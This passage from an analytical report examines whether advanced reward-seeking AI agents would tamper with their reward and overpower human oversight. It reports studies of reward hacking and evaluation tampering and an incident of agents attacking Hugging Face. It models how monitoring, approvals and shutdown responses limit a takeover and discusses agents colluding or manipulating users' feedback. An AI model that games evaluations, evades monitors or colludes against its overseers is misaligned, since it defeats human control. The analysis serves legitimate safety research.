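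Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, note that neither retraining the models not to game nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering. They rate the evidence as only "weakly plausible", a label that describes its quality and direction, not a probability. Their main doubt is whether the tampering would occur without such artificial training. The experiment showed that gaming can develop into tampering, but it can't show how the rate of tampering changes with ability, and a figure from 2024 is a poor guide to current models.

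METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

It is tempting to line these figures up by date or by model and look for a trend. But they are percentages of different things:

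| Source | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Denison and colleagues | 0.14% | Trials after training in environments open to gaming |
| Thaman | 13.9% for R1-Zero | Runs with no planted exploits |
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | 17.2% on average | Three-game sessions with planted exploits |
| Zheng and colleagues | 69% | Runs selected for close examination |

Zheng and colleagues found exploits in 314 of 456 runs (69%), but this isn't the overall rate, because they had selected those runs from more than 31,000 and included some in which someone had deliberately elicited the exploit. The overall rate would be about 1% if none of the other runs contained an exploit. It could be higher, because we can't tell from the selected runs how many of the others did.

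Comparisons between models also depend on whether cheating is counted per game or per session. An agent that cheats in 6% of games, independently each time, will cheat at least once in about 17% of three-game sessions. If another model's rate were reported as 6% per game, it would seem to cheat much less often, even though the two rates are the same.

The measured rate also depends on the environment and on how closely people look. When Thaman added simple protections, such as hiding files the agent didn't need, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, a detector that saw only the agent's transcript and the result classified 36% of runs correctly. Their full system, which also recorded what happened inside the evaluation, was right in 96% of the cases where it reached a verdict.

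In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and declined to calculate a combined effect for similar reasons. Studies that use different tasks, numbers of attempts or ways of judging success may not be estimating the same quantity.

### What would isolate capability

A proper test would change the model's ability and as little else as possible. Researchers could train several sizes of one model with the same data and the same later training, and repeat each training run to see how much the results vary by chance. They would also have to check that the models had the same motives, perhaps with the method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3. If training continued during the test, the models' initial exposure to each exploit would matter too, since Lyu and colleagues found that exposure predicts which exploit takes hold.

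To measure each model's ability, the researchers could first ask it to find as many exploits as it can. They could then give it ordinary tasks with the same exploits available and count how often it uses them unprompted. They would need a separate count for exploits that alter the evaluation. Because a stronger model has less need to cheat on an easy task, the researchers should run the comparison once with identical tasks and once with tasks adjusted so that all models succeed honestly at about the same rate.

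Cohen's inference would gain support if more capable reward-seeking models intervened more often in the adjusted tasks. If they found more ways to intervene but used them no more often, that would count against it, unless the models had good reason to expect to be caught. None of the studies above controls for all of these factors. The DeepSeek comparison holds the architecture and initial training fixed but changes the later training, and the search experiments in *SpecBench* hold the model fixed but don't count interventions separately.

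### A conjectured threshold

Existing rates might also be a poor guide to the future if behaviour changes abruptly at some level of capability. Wang and Huang (2026) conjecture such a change in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They first prove, under a few general assumptions, that an agent trained against an incomplete evaluation will put too little effort into the qualities that the evaluation doesn't measure. They then suggest that above some level of capability, an agent that had been gaming a fixed score will start to spend effort on making the evaluation itself worse.

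The reasoning is economic, and a simplified version shows how it works. Suppose an agent has B units of effort. It spends e of them on its work and m on making its output harder to assess, and its reward is

2√e + c × m

After e units of work, one more unit adds about 1/√e, so each unit adds less than the one before. A unit spent on degrading the evaluation always adds c. If c is 0.1, work adds more until e reaches 100, and degrading the evaluation adds more after that. An agent with 64 units of effort will therefore spend them all on work, while an agent with 144 units and the same goal will spend 100 on work and 44 on degrading the evaluation.

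The threshold depends on the payoffs, though. If evaluators improve along with the agents, so that a unit of degradation is worth only 1/B, then an agent with more than one unit of effort never gains by degrading the evaluation, however capable it becomes. If degradation instead has diminishing returns, as work does, and adds 2√m, then the agent splits its effort equally between work and degradation at every level of ability, so there is no threshold in that case either.

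Wang and Huang's conjecture is still unproved. They argue that the benefit of degradation must overtake the benefit of work at some threshold of capability, but they assume that the payoff from manipulation grows with capability. A full proof would also have to show that the net benefit keeps moving in the same direction as capability increases, which they haven't shown in general. They also conjecture that just above the threshold, a more capable agent could leave people worse off than a less capable one would.

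The degradation they describe is also milder than the intervention in Cohen's argument. Their agent produces work that is harder for people and their tools to evaluate, such as longer chains of actions or more intricate reasoning, but it doesn't alter the evaluator's code. Some of this could happen without any intention to mislead, because capable agents do complicated things. An agent could cross the threshold while people kept full control of the system that delivers its reward, even as they became less able to tell what they were rewarding.

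## Whether a stronger agent defeats people who try to stop it

Cohen's sixth assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal player in a game, "if winning is possible". Even a very clever agent that wants control of its reward might face a game that nobody in its position could win. Cohen relies on his fifth assumption to rule this out in most cases.

### The burden of proof

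According to the fifth assumption, an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably achieve anything that no conceivable theoretical argument rules out. This puts the burden of proof on whoever says the agent can't win. Cohen explains why in his 2022 essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, while discussing whether an agent could find an experiment with little downside. Saying that no way exists is a claim about every plan open to the agent, and finding flaws in a hundred plans leaves almost all of them unexamined.

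The lack of a disproof is a good reason not to be confident that the agent will fail, but it doesn't show that the agent would probably succeed. How much we learn from it depends on how likely we would be to find a disproof if no winning plan existed. Someone might start at even odds on whether such a plan exists. If a disproof could be found in 90% of the cases where there is no plan, its absence raises the probability of a plan to 91%. If a disproof could be found in only 10% of those cases, the probability rises only to 53%.

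Disproofs are easiest to find where physics or mathematics settles the matter, as with sending a signal faster than light, and are much rarer for claims about people. Nobody can prove that no email would persuade a particular head of government to resign tomorrow, but few of us would conclude that such an email probably exists. Cohen could reply that we base our doubts on the emails people write, a tiny sample of the possible ones. That seems right, but it leaves the probability unknown rather than showing that it is high.

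### A sealed room

Cohen thinks someone could meet the burden of proof in at least one setting. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent works in episodes and tries to maximize only its reward in the current one. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for any remaining steps.

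While the door is closed, no information can leave the room, so the agent can't affect anything outside. By the time the door opens, the agent has received every reward it cares about, so gaining power over the outside world would then be of no use to it. This argument covers every possible plan, as the burden of proof requires. It shows that a takeover wouldn't increase the agent's reward, but not that a takeover is impossible, since the operator might leave the room and act on the agent's advice.

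But the agent has to learn how its reward works, and Cohen and colleagues point out that it could get this wrong. It might form a version of the proximal hypothesis in which its reward is whatever number the computer's memory eventually holds. Ordinary experience would not rule this out, and an agent that believed it would have a reason to care whether anyone altered the memory after the episode.

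To deal with this, they give such hypotheses very little initial weight. A hypothesis in which outside events affect the reward must track those events during the episode, which should take more memory than treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens. They multiply the initial weight of each hypothesis by a number β, between 0 and 1, once for every cell of memory it uses during an episode. If β is 0.1, a hypothesis that needs six extra cells starts with a millionth of the weight it would otherwise have.

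Cohen and colleagues call a hypothesis benign if the agent's actions can't affect its reward by way of the outside world. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign hypotheses approaches 1. The proof has several conditions:

- Every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign must need more memory than the truth does. The evidence for this is indirect. Among agents with above-median scores on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, those that dealt with larger environments used more memory.
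- The room must leak nothing, and nobody may tamper with the computer.
- The result holds only in the limit. For the period before that, they argue informally that the agent will learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

The algorithm is also far too demanding to run, because the agent would have to simulate the entire world.

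Even if all the conditions hold, the proof covers only the outside world. The agent still has a reason to give the operator answers that are convincing rather than correct. It might also threaten the operator, and a successful threat would be a small intervention in reward provision. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this extremely dangerous, because the agent can't carry out the threat if the operator does nothing after leaving the room.

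BoMAI somewhat supports Cohen's fifth assumption, because it suggests that people can find a disproof in at least some cases where one should exist. But people have to give up a lot to get such a disproof. Cohen writes that the arrangement would be "a bit of an ordeal to set up properly", and he doesn't expect it to become common without regulation. Many agents now have access to computer networks, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did. For agents like these, nobody is likely to find a disproof even if no winning plan exists, so the lack of one is little evidence that such a plan exists.

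### Ratings and rules

If winning is possible, the agent's chances depend on how much stronger it is and on the rules of the contest. Chess players measure differences in strength with Elo ratings. A player rated D points above an opponent can expect an average score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D ÷ 400))

A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91%, and a lead of 800 points gives 99%.

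The same advantage can produce very different results over many rounds. As with the 20-step plan described earlier, an agent that wins 90% of rounds has only a 12% chance of winning all 20. Assuming no draws, it would need a lead of about 580 points for an even chance of winning them all, and about 910 for a 90% chance. However, a player with only a 5% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, if failures carry no penalty.

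A struggle over a reward channel could follow either pattern. An agent that has to go unnoticed through every step of a long plan must win every round. If it can keep trying, people are the ones who must win every round. Much depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and let d be the chance that people respond to a failed one by shutting the agent down for good. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or is stopped, its overall chance of success is

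s ÷ (s + d × (1 − s))

| Chance that a failure leads to shutdown | Overall success if each attempt has a 5% chance | Overall success if each attempt has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 34% | 71% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% |
| 100% | 5% | 20% |

If people act on half of a stronger agent's failures but only a tenth of a weaker agent's, the stronger agent does no better overall, even when it is four times as good at each attempt. So people can offset a large gain in an agent's skill by responding reliably to early signs of trouble.

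One way to add rounds is to have a person approve each of the agent's actions. Cohen argues in his essay that this offers basically no extra safety against a dangerously advanced agent, because a plan for gaining power already had to look harmless. That is true if the person approving the actions would catch only what someone else would have caught. But if they sometimes notice things that others miss, every approval is another round the agent has to win. If each action had an independent 1% chance of being detected, a plan with 200 actions would go undetected only 13% of the time. Cohen would presumably answer that a strong enough agent makes the 1% negligible.

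### Chess with missing pieces

People would start with the power stations, factories and armies, while the agent might start with very little. Chess gives a rough idea of how far skill can make up for a lack of resources, because the stronger player can give odds by starting without some of the pieces.

The developers of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, have built versions for odds games, in which the stronger player starts at a disadvantage. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) covers two matches that Leela started without a knight, against grandmasters whose ratings were almost identical to each other. Leela lost clearly to David Navara in March 2024. The developers then replaced its ordinary network with one trained for odds games, and it clearly beat Awonder Liang that December. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds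 games* (2024), a specialised network also won an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 14 wins, two draws and two losses.

People do much better with more time. All six of Liang's losses came in games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. In January 2025, Joel Benjamin had an hour per game and narrowly won an eight-game match, according to a forum thread titled *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Benjamin had been IBM's grandmaster consultant when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

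Games that Leela starts without a rook show the effect of time more clearly. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, compares Leela's fast games against grandmasters in the world's top 50 with a slow tournament against weaker players. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the result of a match between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, who expected the missing rook to matter more.

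| Missing piece | Opponents | Time for each human player | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Navara, 2024 | Fast games | 2, 2, 6 |
| Knight | Liang, 2024 | Fast games | 6, 7, 1 |
| Knight | Benjamin, 2025 | 60 minutes plus 30 seconds per move | 1, 5, 2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move | 7, 5, 2 |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move | 39, 11, 9 |
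| Rook | Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move | 18, 8, 5 |

Without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones in Jerusalem. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 588 points above an opponent is expected to score about 97%. Leela also played at high speed in Jerusalem, so the drop probably comes mainly from the extra time its opponents had. The comparison is rough, since many of the Jerusalem players were young and probably stronger than their ratings. Similarly, in a struggle over infrastructure, the agent would benefit from forcing people to react within minutes, and anything that slowed events down would help the people.

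A material advantage doesn't make up for careless play. In Jerusalem, no player with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by another chess program, beat Leela at rook odds, and some players lost with scores of 90–92%.

In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive fast games against a version of Leela that gives up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that international masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest players at fast chess, came out ahead, by 20 points to 14. He had a losing record on the first day and credited his win to earlier practice against Leela's queen-odds versions. People facing a takeover attempt might not have the chance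 to recover from early losses.

Enough extra material beats skill, but the amount needed depends on the time available and has risen quickly as the program improved. More computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that, with its usual search method, Leela got better at odds chess as it examined more positions per move, up to about 800 positions at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Beyond those limits, it began to play like the strongest ordinary engines, which are worse at odds chess.

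This is probably because an ordinary engine looks for the best move against an opponent who also plays well. If Leela starts without a queen, every move loses against such an opponent, so the engine has little basis for choosing among them. To win, it has to find positions in which a person will make a mistake. A new search method that accounts for such mistakes gained another 150 Elo points against people online.

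Beating a suboptimal player is partly a separate skill from playing well, which matters for Cohen's sixth assumption. The agent needs an accurate model of its opponent's mistakes. Leela's odds versions had played more than a million games online by December 2025, which gave the developers plenty of evidence about how people lose. An agent could learn a lot about people from text and ordinary work, but it would have far less practice at fighting them for control of infrastructure.

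The rules of chess also keep the handicap fixed. Leela can't persuade its opponent's pieces to switch sides or buy new ones, and its opponent can't add a second queen halfway through or switch off the computer. In a real contest either side could change the balance of resources, so a rook handicap doesn't correspond to a fixed real-world advantage.

### How weak players beat strong programs

In chess, the stronger side usually wins unless it gives up material. In Go, however, a weak program has beaten a superhuman one on equal terms. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train the weak program solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), although human amateurs beat it easily. It wins by luring KataGo into serious blunders.

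In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the attack still worked even when KataGo used up to ten million steps of search per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program defended well against the original opponent but still had other weaknesses. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new opponent, using a different trick, beat the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games when KataGo was limited to 512 steps of search per move. The trick worked less well when KataGo searched more. Versions trained since then may be harder to beat.

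Elo ratings can't describe this situation because they give each player a single number, and these three players form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The special opponent beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the special opponent. A 97% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, which would place the special opponent far above KataGo and even further above any amateur.

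Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, studied how common such cycles are. They call a game n-bit communicative if each player can pass n bits of information to the other through their moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. They prove that such a game contains a cycle of at least about 2^n strategies. Even noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies, and Go allows at least 1,000 bits.

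Most of these strategies are weak. Czarnecki and colleagues propose that cycles are most common at fairly low levels of skill and become rare near the top, giving the game the shape of a spinning top. They found this shape in nine real games. If it also holds for a struggle over infrastructure, an agent that plays nearly perfectly would have few weaknesses for people to exploit. But KataGo was already better than any human player and still belonged to a cycle, so an agent can be well above human level and still be far from the top of the game. Their results also concern symmetric two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and a real struggle may not fit that description.

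This gives people some hope of defeating an agent that is generally more capable than they are, especially if they hold a copy of it. KataGo's opponents trained against a fixed network, and defenders could similarly test a copy of the agent many times to look for situations it handles badly. The agent has no copy of humanity to practise on. But people have weaknesses too, and an agent that is worse than people at most things might find one, so the danger could begin before an agent is superior overall.

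### An impossibility theorem

Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, goes further and proves that under certain conditions no superhuman AI can exist. By his definition, a superhuman AI outperforms a representative human in at least one game, is never outperformed by that human in any game, and never plays in a way that experts would judge below average. "Outperforms" means getting a higher expected payoff however often the two repeat the contest, with each taking both roles equally often. There are three further assumptions:

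- **Access.** The human can read and copy the AI's source code at any time, and so knows its strategy.
- **Rationality.** The human chooses the best possible reply to that strategy.
- **Freedom of the mind.** The AI can't copy the human's brain or otherwise predict what the human will do.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The total payoff grows as they continue, but a player who continues risks letting the other stop first. In a simple version with ten moves, whoever stops at move t gets t + 1 and the other player gets t − 1. If neither stops, the player who moved first gets 12 and the other gets 10.

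Under standard game theory, the first player should stop immediately. At move 10, the second player gets 11 by stopping and 10 by continuing, so they should stop. The first player can foresee this, so they should stop at move 9 and get 10 instead of 9. The same reasoning applies to every earlier move, so the first player stops at move 1 and gets 2, while the second player gets nothing. In experiments with long games of this kind, people overwhelmingly continue at their first opportunity and earn much more as a result.

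An AI that stops at once would therefore be below average and, by definition, not superhuman. Ismail shows that a superhuman AI must continue at the first move at least a quarter of the time. But then the human, who has read its code, can exploit it. If the AI plans to stop at move 8, for example, the human stops at move 7 and gets 8 to the AI's 6. The AI can't prevent this by stopping one move before the human, because it can't predict the human's choice. The human outperforms the AI, which contradicts the definition, so no superhuman AI exists.

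Ismail's definition needs the part about below-average play. In the ten-move version, an AI that always stops immediately gets 2 to the human's 0 when it moves first, and 0 to the human's 2 when it moves second. It is never outperformed, and it fails to be superhuman only because experts would consider it a poor player. Ismail acknowledges that this part of his definition is subjective.

The theorem also doesn't refute Cohen's argument. Ismail's definition requires the AI to do at least as well as its opponents in every game, but an agent that wants control of its reward has to win only one. Knowing its strategy may not help people in that game. In the coin game described earlier, a player who always leaves a multiple of four coins will win even if the opponent knows the strategy. The stakes may also be higher than in the centipede game, where both players can do well and being two points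 behind doesn't matter much. In a struggle over resources, one side may lose the ability to compete at all.

Ismail's three assumptions are demanding as well, and he accepts that if any of them fails, a superhuman AI may be possible. The assumption of rationality conflicts directly with the premise that people are suboptimal players. People with access to a model's weights may still be unable to work out what it will do, let alone find the best reply. Ismail recommends making research on such systems widely accessible so that people can study their strategies. The Go results suggest that this could help, since KataGo's opponents were able to train against its network. But they found only a good reply to one program in one game, while Ismail's argument requires a human to find the best reply in every game.

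### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that intelligence is the right thing to compare. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes it from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today can alter the planet's climate, while prehistoric people, with much the same brains, could not. Modern people have more power because they have more knowledge and better technology, including AI. On this view, people confronting a dangerous agent would have AI tools of their own, and society can try to keep highly capable systems from gaining power.

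Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that there would be few real-world tasks at which AI outperformed people by as much as it does in chess. They expected trained people to keep up in forecasting and in persuading others to act against their own interests. Mathematics now looks like an exception, since AI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved Valiant's conjecture. The implications for a contest with people are less clear, because a mathematician can check a proof without anyone's cooperation, while a plan to control infrastructure depends on the behavior of many other people.

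The usual argument that a stronger agent would win is that intelligence produces power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) begins from a picture in which "intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force". People invented the technology that makes them more powerful than their ancestors, and a more intelligent agent could invent more. It could also use much of the technology people already have. If people rely on AI for their defence, they may depend partly on systems very similar to the agent they are trying to stop.

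Both sides can accept that intelligence leads to power and disagree about how fast. An agent needs time to turn good plans into money, equipment and influence, and people may notice while it does so. Imagine an agent that starts with a thousandth of the resources it needs, which means it has to double them about ten times. If people have a 5% chance of discovering and stopping it each month, its prospects are as follows:

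| Time per doubling | Chance of reaching the goal with a 5% monthly risk of discovery | Chance with a 1% monthly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 90% |
| 6 months | 5% | 55% |

These invented figures illustrate how intelligence could matter without deciding the outcome. A more intelligent agent might grow faster and be harder to notice, which together raise its chances from 5% to 90%. But some of the time each doubling takes doesn't depend on intelligence, because factories take time to build and banks take time to approve large transfers.

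Cohen's sixth assumption avoids this problem only because it is nearly circular. He says he has no comment on "merely Einstein-level agents". For an agent defined by its intelligence alone, the distinction between intelligence and power matters. Such an agent would probably defeat people who gave it a long time to gain resources and failed to act on its mistakes. Its chances would be much worse if it had to act early, with few resources, against people who were watching closely and prepared to shut it down.

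## What changes when no comparable agent exists

An agent that can defeat people may still have to deal with another agent as capable as itself. If no such agent exists, the mathematical theory of optimal agents fits its situation much better. Whether this helps or hurts people's chances is less clear, because it depends on what the other agent would have wanted.

### AIXI and its equals

AIXI, the theoretical optimal agent, considers only environments that a program could simulate. These can include people and chess programs, but not a second AIXI, because no program can compute AIXI's actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes AIXI as made of more powerful stuff than its environment.

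This matters because AIXI learns by reweighting its hypotheses, and a hypothesis that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight whatever the evidence. If the true environment starts with a positive weight, AIXI's predictions about the results of its own actions converge on the truth.

The truth's starting weight also limits how much extra prediction error AIXI can make while learning. Suppose we measure error in bits, where giving an event half the probability it deserved adds one bit. If the truth starts with a weight of 1/1,024, AIXI's total error will be at most 10 bits more than that of someone who knew the truth from the start, however long it runs. If the truth starts with a weight of zero, there is no such limit.

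According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, AIXIs that share an environment may never learn to predict each other. They may also not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists had already run into this difficulty. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about each other in this way while repeating a game forever. They proved that the players will come close to a Nash equilibrium if each one gives some starting weight to the strategies the others actually use. They called this weight a grain of truth. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategy for a player who is unsure which member of the class the others are using.

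Some small classes have this property. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the game repeats and every strategy in the class has the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". A player who expects an opponent from this class does best with a strategy from the class. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that this is no longer true if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

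Adding each missing strategy to the class as it turns up doesn't help. Once the class includes the first player's new strategy, the second player has more to guard against, and the second player's best strategy may now be missing from the class. Adding that one changes the first player's problem again.

*Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, explains why the players can't just simulate each other either. If program A runs program B to predict what B will do, and B runs A for the same reason, neither ever finishes. Perfect prediction would also lead to contradictions. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so they can't both predict each other and win.

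### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program will output 1 with probability greater than p. For a program that always finishes, the oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

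The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, then do the opposite. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is above ½, the program outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always answer no, which would make q zero. If q is below ½, the oracle should always answer yes, which would make q one. Only q = ½ is consistent. Both players also toss a fair coin in the Nash equilibrium of matching pennies.

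Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used a reflective oracle to solve the grain-of-truth problem. The class of all programs that can consult the oracle includes every computable strategy. It also includes agents that plan optimally under uncertainty over that same class. Such an agent can therefore assign some probability to the existence of its equals.

This doesn't guarantee that the agents will play well. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two such agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by adapting to the other, but each has a dogmatic prior, like the one that could keep an agent from ever touching its camera, and so never risks a change. By contrast, the 2016 paper proves that agents that explore by Thompson sampling approach a Nash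 equilibrium in any computable environment, even if they start without knowing the rules or each other's strategies.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and don't explore at random. They supplied the missing proof and showed that each player need not know that the others learn in the same way. But all the players must use the same oracle, and agents built separately by competing companies would have no obvious reason to share one.

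A rival may also be partly predictable. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, considers a sequence in which every second digit repeats the one before it, while the other digits may follow no rule. The standard universal predictor can fail to learn even this pattern, although a normalised version succeeds. Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns such partial rules, including rules that only set limits on a probability. An agent could similarly learn that a rival always cuts the power after an alarm, even if it can't predict anything else the rival does. Knowing this habit might be enough for the agent to win, but the proof doesn't cover how an agent should act on its predictions.

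No real machine could run any of these agents. *Embedded Agency* points out that they need unlimited processing power, as AIXI does. A program can approximate a suitable reflective oracle more and more closely, but it can never compute how close the approximation is.

### When the other players are only people

The theory becomes much simpler if the agent faces only people because, as far as anyone knows, a program could in principle simulate human behaviour. Wyeth and colleagues note that if the opponents' strategies and the rules of the game are all computable, one program can simulate the whole situation from the agent's point of view. The people are then part of an ordinary environment, which AIXI gives some weight from the start.

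This remains true even if people try to predict the agent. Their brains and computers have limited power, so the program that simulates them can include their attempts without an infinite loop. The single-agent results then apply, along with their limits.

A real agent is itself a program, so the theory doesn't strictly rule out that it could model its equals. In practice, though, it can't hold a complete model of a rival as large as itself, let alone of the rest of the world as well. It can't hold a complete model of humanity either, but it may not need one to exploit people's habits.

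Suppose an agent plays matching pennies against a person who shows heads 60% of the time, and the agent wins when the coins match. An agent that notices this habit will always show heads and win 60% of the rounds, and a stronger agent might find subtler habits and win more. Against an equal that tosses a fair coin, every policy wins half the rounds, however strong the agent is. If the equal adapts instead, the agent's best policy keeps changing in response to its own play.

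Cohen's inference that a better optimiser is more likely to find the best policy works best for an agent with no equals, because a best policy exists for that agent to find, though its environment may be complicated. The inference doesn't establish whether that policy would defeat people.

### How a rival changes the odds

A crude model shows how a rival changes the contest. It assumes that each side's chance of gaining control equals its share of the total strength. The agent has a strength of 9, people have 1, and the rival, if there is one, also has 9.

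| Situation | The agent's side wins | The people's side wins | The rival wins alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 90% | 10% | – |
| Rival opposes both | 47% | 5% | 47% |
| Rival joins the agent | 95% | 5% | – |
| Rival joins the people | 47% | 53% | – |

A rival that wants control for itself nearly halves both the agent's chance of winning and people's chance, which falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 19. People's chance keeps falling as more rivals of this kind join, to about 1% if ten agents of strength 9 all fight for control.

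People benefit only if the rival's aims lead it to side with them against the first agent and leave them in control afterwards. If it helps them win and then turns on them, their chance of ending up in control is 10/19 × 1/10, or 1 in 19, the same as if it had opposed them from the beginning. The model leaves out some benefits of rivalry. For example, two hostile agents might expose each other's plans or delay each other long enough for people to shut both down.

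Agents that seek reward may have compatible aims. If each wants to secure its own camera, guarding two cameras may take little more effort than guarding one. In the model, each agent has a 47% chance of success if they fight and a 95% chance if they work together, so Cohen expects such agents to reach an agreement that excludes people. But the agreement would have to last. Once people are out of the way, either agent might gain by breaking it, and no court would enforce it. A deal is more plausible if the agents can inspect each other's programs or jointly build a system that holds them both to the terms.

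Having several agents can also put more people at risk, because an agent can gain by interfering with the feedback a rival gets from its user. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) describes two people who each have an AI assistant that makes vaccines. The users want different mixes of vaccines, and each assistant learns its own user's preference from what that user says. One assistant can get its user's preferred mix by poisoning the other user, who then gives the other assistant no instructions.

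Ward suggests designing the assistants to assume that all people want similar things. An assistant could then learn about its own user by watching the other user, which would give it a reason not to manipulate that user. In a comment, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this would work only temporarily at best, because the assistant would eventually learn all it could and the incentive to manipulate would return. Ward acknowledged the problem and hadn't found a more robust solution.

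### Debate and recursive reward modelling

Some safety proposals have AI systems check one another. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two systems argue before a judge, and the one that convinces the judge gets the reward. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI systems to help them evaluate more capable ones. Cohen describes it as a chain in which each agent seeks the approval of a less intelligent one, and the least intelligent agent seeks the approval of people.

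Cohen argues in his 2022 essay that debate wouldn't restrain a dangerously advanced agent, even though its rival seems to have the right aims, since whatever one debater gains the other loses. Either debater could win by getting the judge to run a program that takes over the world and settles the debate in that debater's favour. An opponent who can warn the judge makes this harder, but the judge may have stopped trusting that opponent, or may think that running the program was their own idea. Both debaters might even urge the judge to run a program, each recommending a different one. Cohen compares relying on the opponent to expecting that neither basketball team will score because the other team is on the court.

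He also cites a role-playing experiment from 2002, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to talk three people into giving it wider access to the world. Two agreed, although all three had believed that nothing could sway them. The sample is tiny and nobody argued the other side, but Yudkowsky was only a human playing the part.

Cohen's other objection is that people would hold many debates, and every one of them would have to be safe. If each debate has an independent 80% chance of being safe, the chance that eight debates are all safe is about 17%. Cohen would prefer an arrangement with a 20% chance of always being safe.

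The rivalry between debaters also depends on the reward machinery. The rules reward only the winner, but two agents that controlled the machinery could both give themselves full reward. Agents that accept the proximal hypothesis would find working together attractive for the same reason as holding paper in front of the camera, because both could increase their reward.

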